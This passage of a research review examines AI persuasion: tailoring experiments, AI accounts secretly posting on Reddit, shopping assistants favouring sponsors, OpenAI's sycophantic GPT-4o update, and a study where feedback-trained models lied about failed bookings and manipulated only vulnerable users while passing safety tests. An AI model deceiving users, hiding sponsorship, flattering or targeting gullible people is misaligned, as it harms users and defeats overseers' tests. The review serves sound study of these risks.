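Sample size explains much of the difference between these results. Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more between messages, so they would probably have missed a gain of 0.43 points. Salvi and colleagues' estimate is so imprecise that it fits either a tiny effect or a large one. Only the British study was big enough to measure an effect of less than one point.

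The effects look more different than they are because the studies used different outcome measures. Salvi and colleagues reported a percentage change in odds, on a five-point scale, and their headline number used a human opponent as the baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues reported an average change in points. A gain of 0.43 points would probably raise the odds by only a few per cent, an increase that also falls within Salvi and colleagues' corrected interval for tailoring.

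**What the model knew** about each person is a less convincing explanation. GPT-4 had six facts about each person in Salvi and colleagues' debates. In the American message experiments it had more, including religion, income, occupation and home city, but tailoring still did not clearly help. Perhaps these were the wrong facts. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from demographic tailoring. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against treating that result as conclusive, arguing that tailoring to personality and moral values should work better. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) responded that they had never ruled out a benefit, and that their result might be a lower bound.

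**Training the model to use personal details** has not made much difference so far. Salvi's and Argyle's teams put the details in the prompt. The British team also trained models to use them, but still gained less than a point in persuasiveness. However, the British team did not use personality scores, so it did not fully answer Teeny and Matz.

The studies disagree about whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, a gap of about three points. Argyle and colleagues had enough participants to detect a gap that large but did not find one. They used a different model and different instructions, and their conversations may have contained fewer facts, but nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

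Tailoring has a better record outside political conversations. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a paper on style and context in AI advice, finds mixed evidence that tailoring makes AI more persuasive, but cites a review of 57 studies in which printed health materials worked better when they reflected the reader's behaviour and attitudes as well as demographics. Knowing how many cigarettes someone smokes lets a leaflet include relevant information that a general one lacks, while knowing a voter's age adds little to an argument about school uniforms.

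### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested tailored AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the team used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. According to its unpublished abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the software worked in the following way:

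1. It assigned each post at random to a generic reply, a personalised reply, or a reply from a model trained on past comments that had earned deltas.
2. For personalised replies only, a language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
3. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies, using the guessed profile if there was one.
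4. Another model compared the candidates in pairs until one was left.
5. An account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

A researcher reviewed the replies for harmful content. The team excluded posts that had since been deleted, leaving 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%) and generic replies 17% (12% to 23%), so the one-point difference could easily be due to chance. The third type of reply earned a delta 9% of the time, and ordinary human comments 3%.

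The comparison with humans favours the AI, because the human figure includes hasty comments and each AI reply was chosen over 15 others. Even so, the abstract reports that the generic replies, which used no profile, did better than 96% of the forum's most successful commenters.

It did have the author's own explanation of what they believed and why, which was probably more useful than a profile. Any chatbot can get the same kind of information in conversation. Plain GPT-4 could read its opponent's arguments in Salvi and colleagues' debates, and the untailored models in the British study could respond to whatever people told them. These experiments therefore measure how much a profile adds when the AI can already respond to what the person says. A profile might help more if the AI could not respond to the person at all.

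When the forum's moderators learned of the experiment in 2025, they complained to the university, mainly because users had come to debate with other people and had never agreed to take part in research. The forum's rules also required users to disclose AI-written comments. Some of the accounts had invented personal histories, and one claimed to be a rape survivor. The researchers answered that people would have behaved differently if they had known, and that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. They later decided not to publish the results.

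The researchers were right that a warning on each comment would have spoiled the test, but that does not justify having no consent at all. In the abstract, they promise to tell the community only after the experiment, when users could no longer refuse. Guessing someone's ethnicity and politics to change their mind also goes further than reading their public posts. A later American trial showed that researchers can get consent without revealing exactly what they are testing.

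### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

For that trial, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. The participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive content. After four weeks of ordinary use, some got a version with hidden instructions. For the next eight weeks, whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, this version argued against the participant's view on it. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

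The hidden campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), about a tenth of the 0.36 SD shift from the single open conversation. If the policy had been on a ballot, the open conversation would have moved about 21 voters in 100 to the chatbot's side, and the hidden campaign about one. The hidden campaign's effect was too small to distinguish statistically from zero.

The hidden version had few chances to persuade. It raised basic income only briefly, in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. Users still rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

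This is reassuring about politics but less so about advice, because few people ask a chatbot about basic income, whereas someone who wants pension advice raises the subject themselves. A smaller experiment in the same trial comes closer to that situation. Before the main campaign, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had instructions to present social media more positively to some of them, and it gave the rest a balanced view. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations (SD), about five times as much as the hidden campaign on basic income, and an effect of 0.101 SD remained three weeks later.

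In Velez and colleagues' trial, participants who already used AI brought a profile written by their usual chatbot, so the new chatbot could adapt to them from the start. The researchers did not randomly withhold these profiles from anyone, so the trial cannot show whether the profiles made the chatbot more persuasive.

### When people have no opinion yet

Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring on a decision that resembles ordinary advice more than a political debate does. They told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that needed flood barriers and asked whether they approved the budget that experts recommended. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. All participants got the same arguments, but for some the assistant explained them with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

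When the assistant used a neutral tone, tailoring made it less persuasive, by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. When it used a warm tone, with praise and emojis, tailoring brought it back to roughly the level of the untailored neutral version, which no other version outperformed.

The tailoring was clumsy, and a subtler version might have worked better. The assistant said it would explain things "based on your background", then added about 21 words that weren't about the budget. More worryingly, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, with no detectable difference between versions. The experiment shows that many people will side with a chatbot against experts even if it has no information about the person using it, but it can't show whether they decided badly, because neither side was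 right in this invented case.

### Memory and requested advice

None of these trials tested whether giving an AI system months of memory makes it more persuasive. The longest lasted twelve weeks and did not vary tailoring.

Long memory could matter because it contains information that a profile doesn't. After a year, a chatbot might have recorded which purchases Helen regretted, which arguments she ignored, and which ones she acted on. It could use that record to try different approaches and keep the ones that work on her. The British study trained models on what had persuaded thousands of other people, not on what persuades one person over time. The small effects found so far are a reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but they don't rule out larger effects from long memory.

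The trials also provide little evidence about advice that people ask for. Most participants in the political experiments already had an opinion, and the AI argued against it. Helen would come to the chatbot because she does not know what to do, so she would probably be more willing to accept an answer.

In advice, a personal detail such as the interest rate on James's credit card can also be a good reason in itself. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which, in two of three tasks, people agreed with AI advice more often when the explanation used their own decision criteria. Such tailoring might make good advice easier to accept, but it could also make a bad recommendation look as though the adviser had considered everything, which would benefit a seller who pays for the recommendation.

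To separate the two, researchers would have to measure whether people made better decisions as well as whether they changed their minds. They could recruit volunteers who agree that the advice may vary in ways they aren't told about, switch memory on for a random half, and let everyone bring their own questions for several months. Within each half, some would get an honest adviser and others an adviser with a hidden preference for one product. Memory would be a benefit if it mainly helped people with the honest adviser choose well, but the worry about Helen's pension would be justified if it mainly led people with the other adviser to buy the wrong product.

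## Shopping assistants and advice paid for by sellers

Sellers will pay to be recommended, so a company can make money from an adviser with a hidden preference for one product.

### The same laptop question, answered for the buyer and for the seller

Maya, a hypothetical nursing student, asks a shop's AI assistant for a laptop. She can spend up to $900, mostly writes notes and makes video calls, and needs a battery that lasts through a 12-hour hospital placement. The shop has three candidates:

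- The Alder costs $650 and runs for 14 hours.
- The Cedar costs $600 and runs for 11 hours.
- The Birch costs $880 and runs for 8 hours, with a sharper screen and faster graphics.

The Birch's maker pays the shop 8% commission on each sale, and the other two makers pay 1%.

| | Assistant working for Maya | Assistant working for the Birch's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Alder, Cedar, Birch | Birch, Alder |
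| On the Alder | "It will last your whole placement and leave you $250." | "A decent basic machine, though some students outgrow it." |
| On the Birch | "The battery won't last your placement, and you don't need the graphics." | "After a long day on the ward, you'll appreciate the sharper screen." |
| Left out | Nothing that would change her choice | The Birch's battery life, the Cedar and the commission |

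Nothing in the second column is clearly false. The assistant uses what Maya said about her placement to sell her a screen, and leaves out the one number that rules out the Birch. If she buys it, she will pay $230 more than for the Alder and the battery will run out four hours early, while the shop will earn about $64 more in commission ($70.40 instead of $6.50).

The shop could produce the second column in several ways. The simplest is a line in the assistant's standing instructions telling it to promote the Birch. The shop could also sell the top position to the highest bidder, or tell the model how much commission each sale earns and ask it to take that into account.

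Developers can also train a model to place ads, and *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes two methods. Developers can give the model examples of well-placed ads to imitate, or they can have a language model classify each user's reaction to an ad as acceptance, indifference or rejection and use the results as rewards.

Finally, the shop can filter the list before the model receives it. If the only laptops on the list are the Birch and something worse, even an honest assistant will recommend the Birch.

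An investigator who read the standing instructions could find an order to promote the Birch, but would have to compare a filtered list with everything the shop sells to notice the filtering.

### Advertisements fitted to personality

The second assistant fitted its pitch to Maya's day. Experiments that Sandra Matz and her co-authors published in 2024 provide early evidence that tailored messages written by AI can affect what people will pay. In the most realistic experiment, the researchers already had personality scores for 297 people. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers, both tailored to that person's most distinctive trait.

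People who saw the personalised Rome ad first said they would pay $117 more for the trip than people who saw a generic ad first. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of very roughly $5 to $230. Comparing each person's answers to both ads gave a smaller gap of $58. There was no significant difference for the trainers in either comparison. Nobody spent real money, and people often name a higher price in a survey than they would actually pay.

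Product type also matters. In *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write messages about flu vaccination and smartwatches for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Among 189 participants in China, tailoring worked in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic, with conscientious people preferring the vaccine message written for them.

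The smartwatch messages suggest why. The version for people high in openness called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about its functions. The version for down-to-earth people covered health data, calls and payments, and participants overall preferred it. When the researchers made every message mention the same main functions, tailoring worked for several traits and topics. They also found that some styles, such as an outgoing tone for a music festival, appealed to people regardless of personality.

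The first two experiments compared messages written for opposite personalities, so they can't show that a tailored message beats a good untailored one. But they suggest that tailoring helps only when the message still describes what the product does, which fits the finding in the political trials that information accounted for most of the persuasion.

### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

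An assistant can do more than an ad because it also answers questions and describes competing products. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. They picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were on average no better or worse than the others.

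Some participants used an ordinary search page. The rest talked to an assistant that ran on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had favoured. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero for accuracy.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
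|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give about 20%. Moving from a search page to a conversation therefore made little difference, while instructing the assistant to persuade shifted about 34 more shoppers in every 100. The five models were about equally effective. Only 22% of the people who used the openly persuasive assistant without labels noticed any bias. Those who did could usually tell which books it was promoting, so the main difficulty was noticing the bias.

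The researchers conclude that labels are not enough, which is probably right, but the experiment doesn't show that labels do nothing. The labelled version reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, and the reported standard errors imply a 95% interval from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The labelled and unlabelled versions ran a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

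Shoppers also can't tell from a label on one book that the assistant is slanting its descriptions of all the others. A more specific warning may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people on policy topics, found that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. For Maya, the equivalent would be "This assistant earns more if you buy the Birch."

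The assistants promoted sponsored books in large part by talking down the alternatives, and rarely by outright fabrication. They added caveats to unsponsored books and described them briefly and flatly, while descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. These two habits predicted whether readers chose a sponsored book more strongly than tailoring the pitch to the reader did. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this is a correlation, and the habits may not have caused the choices.

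The stakes were low. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1, and about two-thirds took the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who care that little about a book are probably easy to steer, and Maya would likely think harder about $880. But she can judge a novel's description more easily than a processor's.

An earlier experiment found an effect of broadly similar size. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a GPT-4 assistant secretly favoured one of two products. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if it had favoured the other one.

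### Whether models go along with a sponsor

Salvi and colleagues directly ordered the models to persuade, but a softer cue is often enough. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told 23 models that they were booking assistants for a company with airline sponsors, and suggested that they prioritise those airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar unsponsored one at roughly half the price.

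Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Rates for the newer models ranged from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, both since replaced. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. Some of that difference is reasonable, since $700 matters less to a rich traveller, but neither group gets anything extra for the money.

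In a second test, the user had already chosen an unsponsored airline. When models brought up the sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. They hid the price less often, 21% of the time, and the researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stopovers.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% among the open models and from 53% to zero among the OpenAI models.

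This is good advice for Maya, since a table with a row for battery life would reveal the Birch's weakness. But the models in the test were given both flights. A table can't include a laptop that the shop has already removed from the list, and it only protects buyers who know to ask for one.

In a more serious case from the same study, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small, very expensive short-term loans. A user then described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models brought up payday loans in all 200 replies, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000.

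The scoring counted any mention of the loans, including warnings against them. A check of 30 replies suggested that such warnings were rare, although with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 10%. Even at that rate, the result is alarming, because someone like James, who owes $3,500 on a credit card and has two children to support, could end up with a second debt worse than the first.

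### Advertising in ChatGPT

These experiments put the sales pitch inside the answer, which OpenAI promises not to do in ChatGPT. It began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, for adults on the Free and Go plans. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August.

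OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the current help page, says that ads appear below the reply with a clear label, and that advertisers cannot change or rank what ChatGPT writes. By default, the chatbot can't even see the ad. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) and Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describe how the separate ad system works:

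1. It turns the conversation into search queries and numerical summaries, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for this purpose interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. An auction helps decide which ad appears.

Ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers, but the system uses the current conversation to choose ads, even when personalisation is off. When personalisation is on, the system can also draw on ChatGPT's personalised replies, past chats, memory and the user's earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never the chats themselves.

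PPC Land reports that OpenAI's privacy policy now also allows advertisers to send the company information about purchases, without specifying which kinds. This could help OpenAI learn which ads lead to sales.

OpenAI has become more explicit about the role of money in choosing ads. In February, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, the most relevant would come first. The help page now says that the order also depends on advertisers' bids. Advertisers can also bid through software from two outside companies, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

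OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. It doesn't name debt as one of these topics, and it accepts some financial advertisers. James could use a free account to ask how to pay off his credit card and might see an ad for a loan below the answer.

Other companies sell ads around AI answers. In May 2025, Google introduced them on desktop computers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, according to Maier and colleagues. Microsoft's Copilot and Quora's Poe were already using chat history to personalise ads in 2024, according to *Ads that Talk Back* (2024).

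Keeping ads out of answers is a valuable protection. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that a separate, labelled ad shifts far fewer choices than an assistant that argues for the product. Users also seem to want ads kept separate. In a small 2025 survey reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 31 of 48 people called ads in chatbot responses unacceptable, and two called them acceptable.

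Outsiders have to take OpenAI's word for this. They could partly check it by sending the same shopping questions many times from accounts with and without ads, and counting how often each brand appears in the answers. This would catch advertisers' influence on the free plans, but not a bias that affected every plan equally.

### Bad recommendations that nobody paid for

Even a perfect separation would not make the answers neutral. In November 2025, the British consumer group Which? reported that ChatGPT and Perplexity had pointed people to firms that charge for claiming a tax refund, even though people can claim from the government for free. If such a firm kept 30% of a £500 refund, the user would lose £150 that they could have kept by filling in the form themselves.

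The firms did not need to pay the AI companies for this to happen. A likely explanation is that the firms publish many pages about how to claim a refund, and chatbots pick up those pages through training or web search. A rule against paid recommendations would not prevent this. AI companies could instead have their chatbots check official sites first when answering tax and benefits questions, and mention the free option before any paid one.

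### How American law applies to Maya's laptop

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and if it would matter to their choice. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

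According to Wu and colleagues, this covers an ad that looks like an objective ranking but hides that payment determines the order. In 2020, for example, the FTC settled with LendEDU, a website it accused of selling places in supposedly objective rankings of student loans and other financial products.

The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how the agency applies the law to recommendations. Under them, anyone who endorses a product must also disclose any connection to the seller that buyers would not expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement.

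Here is how these rules would probably apply to the second assistant:

- **The ranking** is likely to be deceptive if the shop presents the Birch as the best match for Maya's needs when the commission put it first. Maya expects a shop to make money on whatever she buys, but not that one maker pays eight times the others' rate for a recommendation.
- **The missing battery life** is the clearest violation. Maya asked for a battery that lasts 12 hours, so the omission obviously matters to her choice. A "Sponsored" label would not cure it.
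- **The remark that some students outgrow the Alder** is hard to challenge because it is vague and may be true. Yet this kind of caveat was the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice in the book experiment.
- **The missing Cedar** is probably lawful, since a shop need not show everything it sells. It would be different if the assistant claimed to have compared every laptop in stock.

If the assistant appeared on the Birch maker's own website, Maya would expect it to favour the Birch, so the endorsement rule would matter much less. If she asked a general-purpose chatbot that secretly earned the same commission, a claim of deception would be stronger than it is against the shop, because she would have less reason to expect a sales pitch. A labelled ad for the Birch below an independent answer would normally be fine, as long as the ad was truthful.

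The main weakness is enforcement. Maya cannot sue under the FTC Act, although state consumer laws may let her. She would also have to realise that something was wrong, and most of the shoppers in the book experiment did not. The FTC can demand a company's records, including the instructions it gives its assistant, but it first needs a reason to investigate.

### Whether tailored selling can help buyers

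The best counterargument is that a seller who knows what a buyer needs can offer something better. OpenAI argues, plausibly, that ads help people discover products they would not otherwise have found. A small company with an excellent $600 laptop might have no other way to reach Maya. Salvi and colleagues also point out that a conversation can help shoppers put vague wishes into words and compare options in a large catalogue.

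Their own results offer limited support. People who used the assistants were more satisfied with the experience than people who searched, but no more confident that their book was a good fit. People the assistant had persuaded kept their book about as often as everyone else, so there is no sign that they valued their books less. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points.

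The sponsored books in the experiment were chosen at random, so it could not show a benefit from better matching. A real ad system is designed to pick relevant products and might do better. It also favours sellers who can afford high bids, and they may bid high because the product suits the buyer or because its profit margin is large. A randomised trial of assistants with and without sponsors could show which effect is larger by tracking what shoppers paid and what they returned.

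How sellers pay also matters. If all three makers paid the shop the same flat fee per sale, the fee would give it no reason to prefer the Birch, and it could still use everything Maya said to find her the right laptop. But the shop would still have a reason to sell her a new laptop when her old one only needed a new battery.

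## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattering its users

An AI adviser can mislead people even when no seller pays for its recommendations. If its developer trains it to win users' approval, it may learn to put agreeing with users or flattering them ahead of the truth or their interests. This tendency is called sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

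### What users saw and what OpenAI did

The update changed GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began releasing it on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon posted strange replies from ChatGPT. When one person said they had stopped taking medication, it answered "I am so proud of you" (Gerken, BBC, *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*). Another person said they had saved a toaster instead of some cows and cats in a version of the trolley problem, and ChatGPT called this a clear choice and "not 'wrong'" (CNN, 2025).

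Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A second, more detailed account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it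 did so broadly.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

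The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to flatter would probably pass.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's honesty or personality block a release, even when its metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes. The company admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, although many people had started using ChatGPT for it.

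### How approval changes a model

Developers commonly train a chatbot on approval in four steps, which they repeat many times:

1. People rate replies, either by choosing the better of two or by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a preference model, to predict those ratings, since people can't rate every reply that the chatbot writes in training.
3. The chatbot answers new questions, and the preference model scores the answers. Other signals may score accuracy or safety.
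4. Training adjusts the chatbot to write high-scoring answers more often.

Training on user ratings can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody wants one. If users tend to give praise a thumbs-up in conversations about poems and job applications, the preference model may also score it highly in a conversation about debt.

Suppose James, the delivery driver with the credit card debt, tells a chatbot that he wants to put his inheritance into a friend's food stall. One reply calls the plan brave and tells him to trust his instincts. The other tells him to pay off his credit card first, because the debt costs him $700 a year in interest, and to ask for the stall's accounts before investing. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

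| | Agreeable reply | Unwelcome reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score for accuracy and usefulness | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Share of users who click thumbs-up | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Combined score with 20% weight on thumbs-up | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Combined score with 40% weight on thumbs-up | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Training moves the model towards the unwelcome reply when users' clicks have a 20% weight, but towards the agreeable one when they have a 40% weight. The direction changes at one-third. A developer could cause this reversal just by changing the weights, even if the replies and users' opinions of them stayed the same. OpenAI thinks this is roughly what happened to GPT-4o.

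The agreeable reply leads by only 0.04, but repeated training can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model starts by writing each reply half the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by 1.2. After ten rounds, the odds are 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 to 1, so the model writes the agreeable reply about 86% of the time.

The timing of the ratings also favours flattery. James rates the reply seconds after reading it, but he may not find out for months whether the food stall makes money.

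### A model that manipulates only a few users

The GPT-4o update flattered so many people that the problem became public within days. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown that training on user approval could also produce a fault most users would never see.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot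 learned to encourage it. These responses appeared after only a few rounds of training.

Not all users would realistically reward such encouragement, so the researchers next made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The other 98% came across as independent and rewarded sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the first and advising the second properly. The result also held when the text did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

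An average can hide this manipulation. If 200 of 10,000 users are gameable, and manipulation raises the thumbs-up rate among those 200 from 40% to 90%, the model gains 100 thumbs-ups. The overall approval rate rises by one percentage point, so the new model looks slightly better. A safety test that sampled the same users at random would show a problem in at most 2% of conversations. A test made of standard questions, with no clues about who is asking, might show none.

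Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language on the model trained with 2% gameable users, and it scored about the same as it had before training. To find the problem, a developer would have to compare results for different kinds of users and read conversations like those used in training.

The researchers' fixes were unreliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even at up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

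The study used simulated users, conversations of only one or two turns, and small trained models, so it can't show how often this happens in commercial chatbots. But a chatbot with memory would have far more information about which users it could manipulate than the short descriptions in this experiment.

### What agreement does to people in a conflict

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattery affects people. They first measured how common it was in 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, so GPT-4o already had a milder form of the problem before the April update.

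The study tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster, so humans sided with the poster 0% of the time by design. The models did so 51% of the time, which is a poor result for an adviser.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

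| Effect of the agreeable reply compared with the disapproving one | Imagined conflicts | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the advice | 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |

Agreeable replies had a smaller but still meaningful effect on real conflicts. They raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point out of seven and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point. In letters to the other person, half of those who got agreeable replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

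People also trusted the agreeable chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants told that the advice came from AI trusted it less than those told it came from a human, but they changed their judgements just as much. Labelling the adviser as AI would therefore probably not reduce its influence.

The comparison overstates the effect of agreement. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. They did not include a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the disapproving chatbot made people feel guilty. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

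The experiments show that one short conversation can change how people judge their own behaviour, and that people prefer the chatbot that takes their side. The researchers did not follow up with participants to see whether they apologised. The next section covers separate trials that have tested whether people act on AI advice and benefit from it.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a longitudinal study of 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people, offers some evidence about longer use. Those who had used sycophantic or biased models asked AI more often to make personal judgements and decisions for them.

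### What users approve of in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model classified each conversation so the researchers could study patterns without reading them.

The researchers looked for conversations likely to weaken a person's judgement, in which Claude might confirm a false belief, make moral judgements for the user, or take over personal decisions, for example by writing every message to a partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of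 any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Distorted beliefs arose mostly from Claude agreeing with what users already thought, and much less often from made-up facts. In some conversations, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or government agencies were spying on them.

The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average where users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average where users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for instance by sending a message that no longer felt like their own. Users seem to rate harmful conversations poorly when they notice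 the harm, but sometimes approve of them when they don't.

These results show only a correlation. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unrepresentative. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker answer. The classifier is also imprecise. More than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's own preference models would push Claude towards sycophantic replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and looked at which answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting those answers neither raised nor lowered the rate of sycophancy by much. The preference model was trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset users' preference for agreement.

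### How developers test for flattery now

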